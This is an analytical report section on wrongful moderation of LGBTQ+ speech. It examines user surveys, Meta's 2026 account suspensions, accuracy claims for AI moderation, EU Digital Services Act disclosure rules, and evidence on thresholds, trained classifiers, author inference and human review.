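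Surveys can compare groups, but they depend on what people remember and how they describe it. A documented case can prove that a platform made a mistake, but it can't show how often that happens. Platform data could show the frequency if the company sorted its errors by the kind of speech affected.

### What users report

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked people about posts and accounts that platforms had removed. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported removals more often than others. The researchers also analysed what each group had lost.

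| Group | Typical removed content |
|---|---|
| Transgender people | Posts removed as "adult" although they followed the rules; criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people; posts about trans or queer issues |
| Black people | Posts about racism or racial justice |
| Conservatives | Posts that were offensive or allegedly so, misinformation, posts about Covid, adult content, hate speech |

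The researchers concluded that platforms had often applied their rules correctly when they removed conservatives' posts, while transgender and Black people had more often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. This conclusion is weaker than the comparison of frequencies because it relies on survey answers, and people may leave out whatever broke the rules.

The comparison of frequencies also has a weakness, because a group that posts more will report more removals even if the platform treats everyone equally. Suppose a platform wrongly removes one post in every 1,000, whoever writes it. Someone who posts twenty times a week will lose about one post a year, and someone who posts twice a week will lose about one a decade.

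The finding also concerns transgender people, not LGBTQ+ people in general, and it predates the move to large language models. Still, the complaint about "adult" content fits the findings of the laboratory audits, in which several services classified harmless LGBT text as sexual.

### Mistakes that platforms admitted

In March 2017, creators noticed that YouTube's Restricted Mode was hiding their LGBTQ+ videos. Restricted Mode is an optional filter that schools, libraries and parents use to keep out mature content. Johanna Wright (2017), a YouTube executive, apologised in *Restricted Mode: How it works and what we can do better* and said the system sometimes misjudged context. One of Wright's examples of a wrongly hidden video showed a man coming out to his grandmother, but another was a parody of a BBC interview that had nothing to do with LGBTQ+ people.

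A month later, YouTube announced that a fix had made 12 million more videos available in Restricted Mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ+ content. LGBTQ+ videos were therefore less than a twelfth of the total. That could still be far more than their share of all YouTube videos, which the company did not publish.

Meta's filter for sensitive content had a similar effect. It hid posts with hashtags such as #lesbian, #trans and #bisexualpride from anyone who had it turned on, according to Techdirt's *Meta’s Moderation Modifications Mean Anti-LGBTQ Speech Is Welcome*. Teenagers had it on by default and got a blank page when they searched for LGBTQ terms. The hidden posts were still on the platform, so a count of removals would not have included them.

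The Oversight Board's 2022 decision on reclaimed Arabic words concerned an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. The account had posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men, with a caption saying it aimed to take back the words' power. Meta removed the post as hate speech, restored it when the user appealed, and removed it again after someone else reported it. It restored the post for good only after a further internal review. Meta's policy already allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way, so the Board called the removal a clear error. It worried that the human reviewers who made the mistake lacked the training or capacity to avoid it, and pointed out that their guidance for Arabic posts was in English.

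Four years later, the Board reviewed a Brazilian Instagram post honouring older lesbians whose relationships others had passed off as "very close friendships". Meta had removed one image under its hateful conduct policy and reversed the decision after the Board selected the appeal, according to The Homoculture's *LGBTQ Content Moderation Is Still Failing Queer Creators*. The Board described the removal as one of a series of "repeated errors" (Herron-Wheeler, 2026, *Meta’s Systematic Failure in Moderating LGBTQ+ Self-Expression*). Repeated errors are stronger evidence than a single mistake, but the Board chooses which appeals to hear, so its cases can't provide an error rate.

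### The account suspensions of 2026

Losing an account is worse than losing a post because the user also loses their followers. Mitch Edelson owns Catch One, which was founded as Los Angeles' first nightclub for Black lesbians. He estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80% while the club couldn't promote itself as usual on Facebook and Instagram (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*).

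Suspensions continued through the autumn. In September, the San Francisco nightclub Beaux lost its third Instagram account (Barmann, 2026, *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram Account*). On October 20, two days after Orlando's Pride weekend, Meta suspended the account of the nightclub Anthem Orlando. In The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026), the owner, Mike Vacirca, says that the notice "named no post or policy" and that nobody had answered the club's appeal. Meta also suspended a second account, whose name had a zero in place of an "o".

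In November, the LGBTQ+ media group GLAAD started a campaign against the suspensions with the activist group All Out and Repro Uncensored, a non-profit that tracks online censorship. A GLAAD spokesperson called the problem "systemic" and said that restoring accounts was not an adequate solution, according to The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026). The campaign's petition, All Out's *Hey Meta*, refers to "hundreds" of wrongly suspended LGBTQ accounts worldwide.

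Most of the counts come from Repro Uncensored, which collects cases through an online form and says its published list is a selection. Attitude's *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April* reports Repro Uncensored's count for that month.

| Count | Place and period | Who counted | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 accounts, some of them about sexual health | Instagram, April 2026 | Repro Uncensored | "Many", according to Meta |
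| At least five prominent accounts | Brazil, May 2026 | Press reports | "Several" |
| More than 70 cases, including artists and public-health groups | Australia, about a year | Repro Uncensored | No figure |
| "Hundreds" of accounts | Worldwide, no period given | The petition's organisers | No figure |

These counts overlap and combine different kinds of cases. Repro Uncensored's list also includes more than 120 LGBTQ+ and feminist accounts in Türkiye that went down during a government crackdown. Removals demanded by a state are serious, but they aren't evidence of how a classifier behaves.

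On November 26, 2026, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* reported that more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts had lost access in the past week, but the Repro Uncensored page it linked to, *50+ Queer Accounts Erased in One Week* (2025), covers a week in November 2025, a year earlier. The petition links to the same page as evidence of a global pattern.

There is also no reliable figure for how often removals are reversed. Waag Futurelab, an Amsterdam research organisation cited by Wells, says most of the European accounts in a dispute with Meta have returned. In San Francisco, some venues got their pages back within a day, some after a public outcry and some never (Jimenez Larios, 2026, *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine*).

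Attention from the press or politicians seems to help users recover their accounts. Two Los Angeles clubs, Club Cobra and Club Chico, got their accounts back after the Los Angeles Times contacted Meta, and Catch One regained its Facebook page after a state legislator did the same. Several Brazilian accounts returned after a newspaper asked about them. A restoration usually suggests that the suspension was a mistake, but an account may stay down only because its owner had no journalist to contact.

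Meta gave the Los Angeles Times no reason for the suspensions there. It said some of the April suspensions were errors, which it had reversed after reviews or appeals, but it defended others. In GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content*, a spokesperson said one account that discussed sexual health frankly had broken the rules on sexual solicitation. The spokesperson also said everyone is "subject to the same set of rules" and called claims of enforcement based on group affiliation baseless.

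That reply addresses an accusation of deliberate discrimination, but not unequal error rates. Those can arise even when a company applies the same rule to everyone, if its model misclassifies some people's posts more often than others'.

### Do the suspensions show bias?

A list of wrongly suspended LGBTQ+ accounts doesn't show whether LGBTQ+ users are at greater risk than others, because that depends on the rate of wrongful suspension in each group. Suppose campaigners list all 300 LGBTQ+ accounts that Meta wrongly suspends in a year, out of one million. If Meta also wrongly suspends 300,000 of one billion other accounts, the risk is the same for both groups, at 3 in every 10,000. If it wrongly suspends only 100,000 of the others, LGBTQ+ accounts face three times the risk.

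Many more LGBTQ+ accounts may have been suspended than the lists show, since many people never report their case. In Women's Agenda's *Meta's crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts*, Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, says the group's Australian cases are probably only a fraction of the total. But wrongful suspensions of other accounts go unreported too, and there may be no equally active group collecting them.

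Meta makes so many moderation mistakes that almost any large group could compile a long list of them. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That implies hundreds of thousands of errors a day across all users.

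Even a proper comparison of rates would leave several possible causes.

Rules on sexual content could explain part of the pattern. Many of the affected accounts belong to leather bars, drag venues, sex educators and sex workers, who are more likely than most users to show bare skin in their posts. A useful test would compare gay nightclubs with straight nightclubs that post similar photographs. If Meta suspended both equally often, the objection would be to a strict rule rather than to unequal treatment, though the rule would still do queer nightlife a lot of harm.

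Malicious reporting is another possible cause. A manager at The Stud, a San Francisco bar that lost its account in July, said that harassers report posts by LGBTQ venues "for fun" until a platform acts, according to Metro Weekly. The host of a queer cabaret in Paris told Index on Censorship that people systematically report many of its performers. If enough reports can trigger a suspension, a model with equal error rates for all users would still suspend more queer accounts because it would receive more false complaints about them.

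Some of the stated reasons are strange enough to suggest a faulty system. The manager at The Stud blamed a year-old post promoting a trans party, but Wells writes that Meta reportedly flagged the bar's page for human trafficking. Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta* says operators of LGBTQ+ venues in Australia reported accusations of "human exploitation", drugs and guns. Similar accusations on two continents are hard to attribute to a few careless reviewers. They could come from a model that mistakes something common in queer nightlife for exploitation, but nobody has shown that straight nightclubs avoid the same accusations.

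Older automated tools or people, rather than Meta's newest AI, must have caused the suspensions reported in late 2025. Repro Uncensored was already reporting a wave of them that November, and more than fifty organisations accused Meta of mass censorship in December. Club Cobra lost its page on New Year's Day. Meta announced its new enforcement systems in March 2026 and says it began experimenting with them that year. The new systems could still have made things worse afterwards.

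### Meta's AI moderation and its accuracy figures

The Meta employees who criticised its AI moderation in the Guardian in November called replacing human reviewers "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré, they also said that some moderation teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, that the AI does particularly badly outside English, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. The employees know the system from the inside, but they offered examples and impressions rather than error rates.

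Meta replied that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, but it did not say how often people made mistakes in those tests. If people were wrong in 10% of cases, for example, the AI would have been wrong in 8.7%. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" includes missed abuse or only wrongful removals.

In the invented example below, people make mistakes equally often on all posts, and the AI doubles the error rate for LGBTQ+ posts.

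| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ posts | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Other posts | 98,000 | 9,800 (10%) | 8,300 (8.5%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI still makes exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall. Nothing suggests that Meta's real figures look like this, and the new systems may well be fairer to LGBTQ+ users than human reviewers were, since reviewers twice wrongly removed the Arabic post. Meta could settle this by publishing the same test results separately for LGBTQ+ content.

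The total number of mistakes could also rise while the rate falls. If an AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but is cheap enough that a platform uses it for twice as many decisions, it will make 74% more mistakes.

In June 2026 GLAAD published a report on AI that lists moderation systems among the technologies harming LGBTQ people, because they wrongly suppress legitimate content. GLAAD asks companies to fix biased training data, maintain human oversight and avoid automating discrimination, according to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*. Human oversight would help most where reviewers have the time and training to understand a post. Otherwise, human errors might just replace automated ones.

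### The same company, other victims

Meta's systems made prominent mistakes with political accounts in the same months. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about ninety minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that a company spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted against the account.

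If the later explanation is right, the suspension was unrelated to what No Kings had posted. Some LGBTQ+ suspensions may have a similar cause. Around Pride, a nightclub posts more than usual, tags many performers and receives a burst of comments, and an automated system for detecting spam or hacked accounts might flag that activity. This could explain why Anthem Orlando was suspended two days after Pride weekend, but so could a wave of malicious reports from people who had noticed the event.

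In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts. According to the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, which Wallace cites, Meta employees admitted in internal messages that his accounts had faced more restrictions than those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The prosecutor's office argued that Meta's technical explanation was less convincing because the errors varied by candidate.

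The prosecutor's argument could apply to LGBTQ+ accounts. Random failures should affect groups roughly in proportion to their size and activity, so a company that blames technical errors for an uneven pattern still has to explain why they affected one group more. The Brazilian court could compare two candidates and order Meta to produce evidence, but LGBTQ+ users have no obvious group to be compared with, and most have no court order requiring a platform to release its records.

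Small and uncontroversial pages have had the same trouble. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users with disabled accounts often cannot appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026) reports that the Board had "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) says that on December 2 the Board opened another case about disabled accounts, involving a profile with pictures of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name.

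These cases make it less likely that Meta's systems single out LGBTQ+ accounts, and more likely that they make many mistakes with all kinds of accounts. The cases don't rule out bias, because a system that makes many mistakes with everyone can still make more of them with LGBTQ+ users.

### Complaints of bias in the other direction

Some religious and gender-critical users say that moderation has suppressed their views. Gender-critical writers hold that sex is fixed and should take priority over gender identity in law and policy. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian feminist writer, lost her Twitter account in November 2018 after posts that included referring to a trans woman as "him". Twitter had recently banned deliberate misgendering. Murphy sued in 2019 (*Murphy v. Twitter*), arguing that the new rule punished a viewpoint and that Twitter had broken its promises to users. A California appeals court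 upheld the dismissal of the case in 2021 because federal law protects a platform's decisions about what to publish, and it did not decide whether the rule was fair.

Murphy mainly objected to the ban on misgendering itself, and would still object if a platform enforced it with perfect accuracy. The gay bars, however, say they broke no rules. The conservatives in Haimson and colleagues' study also reported frequent removals, but the researchers thought many of these were correct under the rules at the time.

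A model that treats the word "transgender" as a sign of abuse could wrongly flag a polite religious objection to transition as well as a message of support. Audits that group comments by topic can't separate critical comments from supportive ones.

Meta has since moved its rules in the direction these critics wanted. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, Kaplan wrote that the company would drop restrictions on politically debated topics such as immigration and gender identity. Meta's revised policy allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Facebook can therefore allow a post that calls gay people mentally ill, which many researchers would label hate speech. An auditor using those researchers' labels would count the post as missed abuse if Facebook left it up, while Meta would count removing it as a false positive.

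### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more disclosure than most laws. Article 15 requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. If they use automation, they must describe its purpose and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". They must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision. Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

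The law does not require a breakdown by the group a post is about or the group its author belongs to. A report could show that automated moderation makes more mistakes in Polish than in German, but not whether it makes more mistakes on posts about lesbians than on posts about football.

The DSA also allows different definitions of an error. A platform might count only the decisions it reverses after a complaint. Suppose it makes 100,000 automated removals, 10,000 of them are wrong, and it reverses 1,000 of those on appeal. It would report an error rate of 1%, although the true rate is 10%. The reported rate would be especially low for groups whose members often don't appeal because they fear revealing more about themselves or expect to lose.

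Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to tell users which rule they applied, the facts behind the decision and whether they used automation. A notice like the one Vacirca described, which identified neither the post nor the policy, would seem to fall well short of this, but his club is in Florida and the DSA protects users in the EU. All but the smallest online platforms also send these explanations to a public European Commission database. Researchers can use it to count decisions by platform, type of violation and use of automation. They can't tell which removals affected LGBTQ+ speech, because the database omits the content of posts and has no field for sexual orientation or gender identity.

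Platforms have a good reason not to record authors' identities. EU privacy law gives special protection to data on sexual orientation, and a database of gay users would endanger them if misused. But a platform could report error rates by the subject of the post without knowing anything about its author. Article 34 of the DSA already requires very large platforms to assess whether their moderation systems threaten free expression or the right to non-discrimination. A company could include separate error rates for LGBTQ+ topics in that assessment, though the DSA does not explicitly require them.

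## What reduces wrongful flags, and what does it cost?

The easiest way for a platform to reduce wrongful flags is to raise the threshold for flagging, but this lets through more abuse. Other methods require good labels, information about authors, or human reviewers' time.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose a model scores 1,000 supportive comments and 100 abusive ones, and the platform is choosing between two thresholds.

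| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive comments wrongly flagged | 120 (12%) | 50 (5%) |
| Abusive comments caught | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 55% |

The higher threshold prevents 70 wrongful flags on supportive comments but leaves up 20 more abusive comments, so it is worthwhile only if one missed abusive comment does less harm than 3.5 wrongful flags. The tradeoff worsens as abuse increases. If a harassment campaign brought 1,000 abusive comments instead of 100, the higher threshold would still prevent 70 wrongful flags but would leave up 200 more abusive comments.

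A platform could raise the flagging threshold only for comments on LGBTQ+ topics. This would bring their false positive rate closer to that of other comments, but all the additional abuse the platform missed would be in comments on LGBTQ+ topics.

How much a platform gains by moving the threshold depends on how well the model separates abuse from acceptable speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts in ToxiGen but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught much more abuse for a moderate rise in wrongful flags. On news comments, Google's service wrongly flagged 58% of the acceptable ones and missed 2% of the abuse. Its AUC was 67%, and no threshold would have kept both errors low.

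In early 2025, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems, required several layers of review before some removals, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

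The measured increase in harmful content was small. In the first quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes was part of the reason.

These figures probably understate the harm to LGBTQ+ users, because hostile posts that Meta's looser rules allow don't count as violations. The digital rights group SMEX criticised Meta's interpretation of the figures for this reason, and cited a 2025 GLAAD report that described a noticeable increase in harmful content aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

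Much of the improvement may have come from removing less. Social Media Today later reported that Meta put its "enforcement precision" at 90%, which suggests that about one removal in ten was still wrong, compared with one or two in ten before the changes. If the American figures were similar, Meta would have had to at least halve its removals to cut mistakes by 75%.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. That is a share of everything people posted, which was hundreds of billions of items. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

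### How much anti-LGBTQ+ abuse do LLMs miss?

A higher threshold for flagging does the most harm when a model already misses a lot of abuse. How much LLMs miss depends largely on how openly hostile the abuse is.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, tested five LLMs from 2024 on 4,299 comments from YouTube, Reddit and X, of which 1,256 were anti-LGBTQ+. The prompt asked for a label and a confidence score but gave no definition or examples. The paper's "true positive rate" equals its accuracy for every model, so it can't be the share of abuse caught. The table's figures for missed abuse are therefore calculated from the accuracy, the false positive rate and the number of comments in each class.

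| Model | Anti-LGBTQ+ comments missed | Other comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 3% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 5% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 7% | 16% |
| o1-mini | about 10% | 28% |

These models missed little abuse but flagged far too many comments that weren't abusive. Phrases such as "gay men", "gay community" and "pride month" were common in the comments that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. The abuse was also easy to recognise, since the f-word was the most frequent word in it apart from function words. For these models on this kind of comment, a higher threshold for flagging might well be worthwhile, even if it let more abuse through.

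Newer models do better on simple sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four current LLMs from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of abuse caught and the share of acceptable text passed.

HateCheck has 325 hateful sentence templates that are the same for seven groups, so Wang and Song could compare a model's misses for one group with its misses for the other six. No model missed hate against gay or trans people significantly more often, but three missed more hate against women, by up to 8.3 percentage points. Wrongful flags on texts about gay people came mainly from reclaimed slurs and slurs with an innocent second meaning. MiniMax also flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge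 it.

This is encouraging evidence that current models handle plain mentions well, although HateCheck has been public since 2021 and its sentences may be in their training data. In the same study, adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt made Hy4 miss 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, because the definition does not list immigration status. A written policy that left out gender identity could similarly make a model miss abuse of trans people.

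Indirect abuse is much harder to catch. *Lost in Moderation* found that the five commercial services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, and that the problem was especially serious for hate against LGBTQIA+ people. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a simple prompt and a sample of ToxiGen statements about LGBTQ people. The model missed 57% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged none of the others. Raising the flagging threshold of such a model would leave up even more abuse without preventing any wrongful flags.

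### Training on labelled examples

A model that better distinguishes reclaimed slurs from abuse could reduce both wrongful flags and missed abuse. MultiPRIDE, a contest held for a conference in Italy in February 2026, tested how well systems can learn this distinction from labelled posts (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). The organisers collected 4,983 Twitter and Reddit posts written in Italian, Spanish and English between 2020 and 2022. Each post contained a slur or another LGBTQ+ term, and the systems had to decide whether the author was reclaiming it.

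The organisers recruited 165 native speakers. Five of them judged each post, and the majority vote decided its label. The organisers tried to balance each group of five by gender and by whether people identified as LGBTQ+, so the labels come only partly from LGBTQ+ people. Nineteen teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested the systems on the rest.

The main score was macro-F1 over two classes, reclaimed and not reclaimed. The two rows on individual posts are about the system with the best text-only score.

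| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed posts | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement between labellers (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Organisers' baseline, text only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best score, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reclaimed posts recognised | 79% | 59% | 37% |
| Other posts mistaken for reclaimed | 3% | 6% | 7% |
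| Best score with author biographies | 0.90 | 0.74 | No biographies |

A platform could use such a system as a second check that clears flagged posts. In the English test set, the winning system would have cleared 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts, along with 45 others. Not all of those 45 would have been abuse, because "not reclaimed" includes neutral mentions. In Italian, the best system would have cleared 110 of the 139 reclaimed posts and only 15 others.

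The English ranking means little because the winner recognised only one more reclaimed post than the runner-up (22 versus 21). With so few posts, the winner's true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%. Labellers also agreed on the English posts only slightly more often than they would by chance, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings.

The Italian scores may be high because systems can learn which words go with which label, and that wouldn't help a platform. In the test set, the word "trans" appeared 451 times in posts that were not reclaimed and 5 times in reclaimed ones. Three variant spellings of one slur appeared 61 times in reclaimed posts and never in the others. A simple statistical model that counts words and short strings of letters came second in Italian (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026, *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*). The organisers had also selected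 posts containing terms such as "pride" and "rainbow", and Ferrando and colleagues warn that systems may depend on such cues. A friendly post without them would be harder to recognise.

Training data of this kind is expensive. MultiPRIDE needed about 25,000 judgments from labellers paid an average of £9.60 an hour, but produced only 147 reclaimed posts in English. Data from another project can't easily replace it. When Crescenzi and colleagues added posts from an Italian dataset on homophobia and transphobia, their system's score fell from 0.90 to 0.83. They think hostile uses of slurs in the added posts made the system worse at recognising reclaimed ones.

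### Did large models beat small ones?

Small trained models mostly beat LLMs in the contest. Only four of the nineteen teams built their main system on a generative model. An LLM system won only one of the five rankings, the English one, where a team called Avahi used Claude 4.5 Haiku and a database of reclaimed terms. The same team placed near the bottom in Italian.

Avahi's Spanish result shows why the ranking is a poor guide for a platform. Its system came ninth of nineteen runs but recognised 91% of the reclaimed posts, compared with 59% for the winner. It also mistook 23% of the other posts for reclaimed, compared with 6% for the winner. A platform mainly worried about silencing LGBTQ+ users might prefer Avahi's system if the platform had another way to catch the abuse.

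Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026), in *I2C At MultiPRIDE*, trained and compared small LLMs and XLM-RoBERTa, a compact multilingual model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in all three languages, with 0.84 against 0.62 in Italian, 0.71 against 0.49 in Spanish and 0.57 against 0.49 in English. But the LLM for Italian and English had only half a billion parameters, and the one for Spanish had seven billion.

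Two Qwen models that Crescenzi and colleagues prompted in Italian, without further training, did even worse. The smaller one labelled 216 of 218 posts as reclaimed, although only 42 were. The larger one, which also received the post authors' biographies, scored 0.43. These results are a good reason not to use a small LLM with only a prompt for this task. They are weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of late 2026, which no team used.

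### Do author biographies help?

Information about a post's writer mostly didn't help the systems in MultiPRIDE, even though annotators in the IYKYK study judged the same slur very differently depending on who they imagined had written it. Of the 24 Italian and Spanish systems that ran both with and without the writers' Twitter biographies, including the organisers' own baselines, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain from adding biographies was 0.03, and the largest loss was 0.15.

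One likely reason is that most people don't state their sexual orientation in their biography. Teams complained that generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid" diluted the useful signals in the post itself. Biographies may still help in the few cases where they clearly state the author's orientation, but this would barely change an average over all posts. Telling an LLM that an author is in-group also had little effect in the earlier tests on reclaimed slurs.

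In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label whether each post's author belonged to the LGBT community. The prompt included the post and the author's biography, with instructions to consider the person's way of writing and any other relevant factor. DeepSeek labelled about 40% of the posts in both languages as written by members of the community. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these labels and combined it with a second model trained to recognise reclaimed slurs.

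The combination did not significantly improve results. In the team's own tests, it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single model without the guesses about identity. It also wrongly labeled some openly hostile posts as reclaimed, including one that hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. The researchers suggest that the signals about the author may sometimes have outweighed the hostile text, but they could not confirm this.

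### The privacy objection

There would be strong reasons not to guess who is LGBTQ+ even if it worked. One is the risk of surveillance, which Chance and colleagues raised. A stored guess could leak, or a government could demand it. A platform that guesses someone is LGBTQ+ also takes away their choice of whom to tell.

Guesses about who is LGBTQ+ would also often be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 authors are LGBTQ+ and a model classifies 79% of each group correctly. It would label about 40 of the 50 as LGBTQ+, along with about 200 of the other 950, so five in six of its LGBTQ+ labels would be wrong. The AIWizards model reached 79% accuracy in Spanish, but only at predicting DeepSeek's guesses, which nobody checked against how the authors describe themselves. Such a model would also favour people who write in a stereotypically queer way, and would not help a lesbian who writes mostly about football.

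Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the labels only to train the system and reported no results about individual users. According to the project's page, the system is "not designed or endorsed" for identifying, inferring or exposing anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. That restriction is in tension with the method, which prompts DeepSeek to make such an inference. It also doesn't bind anyone else who builds a similar system.

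A narrower approach would use only what users have said publicly about themselves. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* comes close to this when it describes pronouns and identity terms in a biography as "self-disclosed signals" that give context to a post. If a man writes "gay dad of two" in his biography, a model that processes it alongside his post uses only information his readers can already see. The platform could make its decision without storing a label for him.

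This answers most of the privacy objection, but it helps only people who are out. A closeted teenager who uses a reclaimed slur among friends would still face the higher risk of a wrongful flag, and might feel pressure to disclose more. Abusers could also add a pride flag to their profiles. A public statement is therefore best treated as one piece of evidence, which can make a friendly reading more likely but can't excuse a plainly hostile post.

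### Advice from simulated community members

Gajewska and colleagues tried adding knowledge about the targeted group instead of about the author. In their system, published in January 2026, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the moderator, receives a post and the name of the group it is about, then labels the post "hate speech", "not hate speech" or "unsure". If its output includes a request for advice, the software retrieves Wikipedia articles about the group and uses them to set up a second copy as a "community agent". The moderator then makes the final decision using the agent's advice.

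The researchers tested this on 100 ToxiGen texts for each of six groups and measured fairness by balanced accuracy. The table shows the results for LGBTQ people.

| Method | Abuse caught | Acceptable texts wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 43% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt with examples | 41% | 0% | 70.5% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 5% | 77% |
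| Moderator with community agent | 77% | 0% | 88.6% |

The agent greatly reduced missed abuse, but it couldn't reduce wrongful flags because the simple prompt had produced none. If about half of the 100 texts were acceptable, zero wrongful flags is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Few of ToxiGen's statements contain slurs, so the experiment didn't test the speech that models most often flag by mistake.

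Balanced accuracy is also an odd measure of fairness because it averages two rates within one group and doesn't compare groups. A system that caught 95% of abuse and passed 75% of acceptable speech about gay people would get the same 85% score as one that caught 75% and passed 95%, but it would wrongly flag five times as much acceptable speech.

It is uncertain how much the advice itself helps. Without the community agent, the moderator caught none of the abuse aimed at LGBTQ people, yet the same Gemini model caught 43% with a simple prompt. The moderator may have answered "unsure" on difficult cases, which would have counted as misses. The agent is also a language model given some encyclopedia articles, not a member of the community, and real members often disagree about what is offensive. Still, if the agent helps a model recognise indirect abuse, a platform could raise its threshold and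 miss less abuse than it would without the agent. This would require extra model calls for every doubtful post.

### Human review and appeals

A platform can also have people review some posts before removing them. *Lost in Moderation* describes a system in which software decides clear cases and a person decides those near the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, 90 comments score between the two thresholds, of which 70 are supportive and 20 are abusive. Suppose reviewers judge 90% of comments correctly.

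| Policy | Supportive comments removed | Abusive comments removed | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no review | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Review of comments between the thresholds | 57 | 78 | 90 |
| Review of everything above the lower threshold | 12 | 72 | 200 |

Reviewing the 90 borderline comments catches nearly as much abuse as the lower threshold, with nearly as few wrongful removals as the higher one. Reviewing all 200 flagged comments prevents far more wrongful removals, because it also covers the 50 supportive comments that the model scored highly. The results depend heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they were wrong about 30% of the borderline comments, perhaps because they didn't know queer slang, the platform would remove 71 supportive comments and 74 abusive ones.

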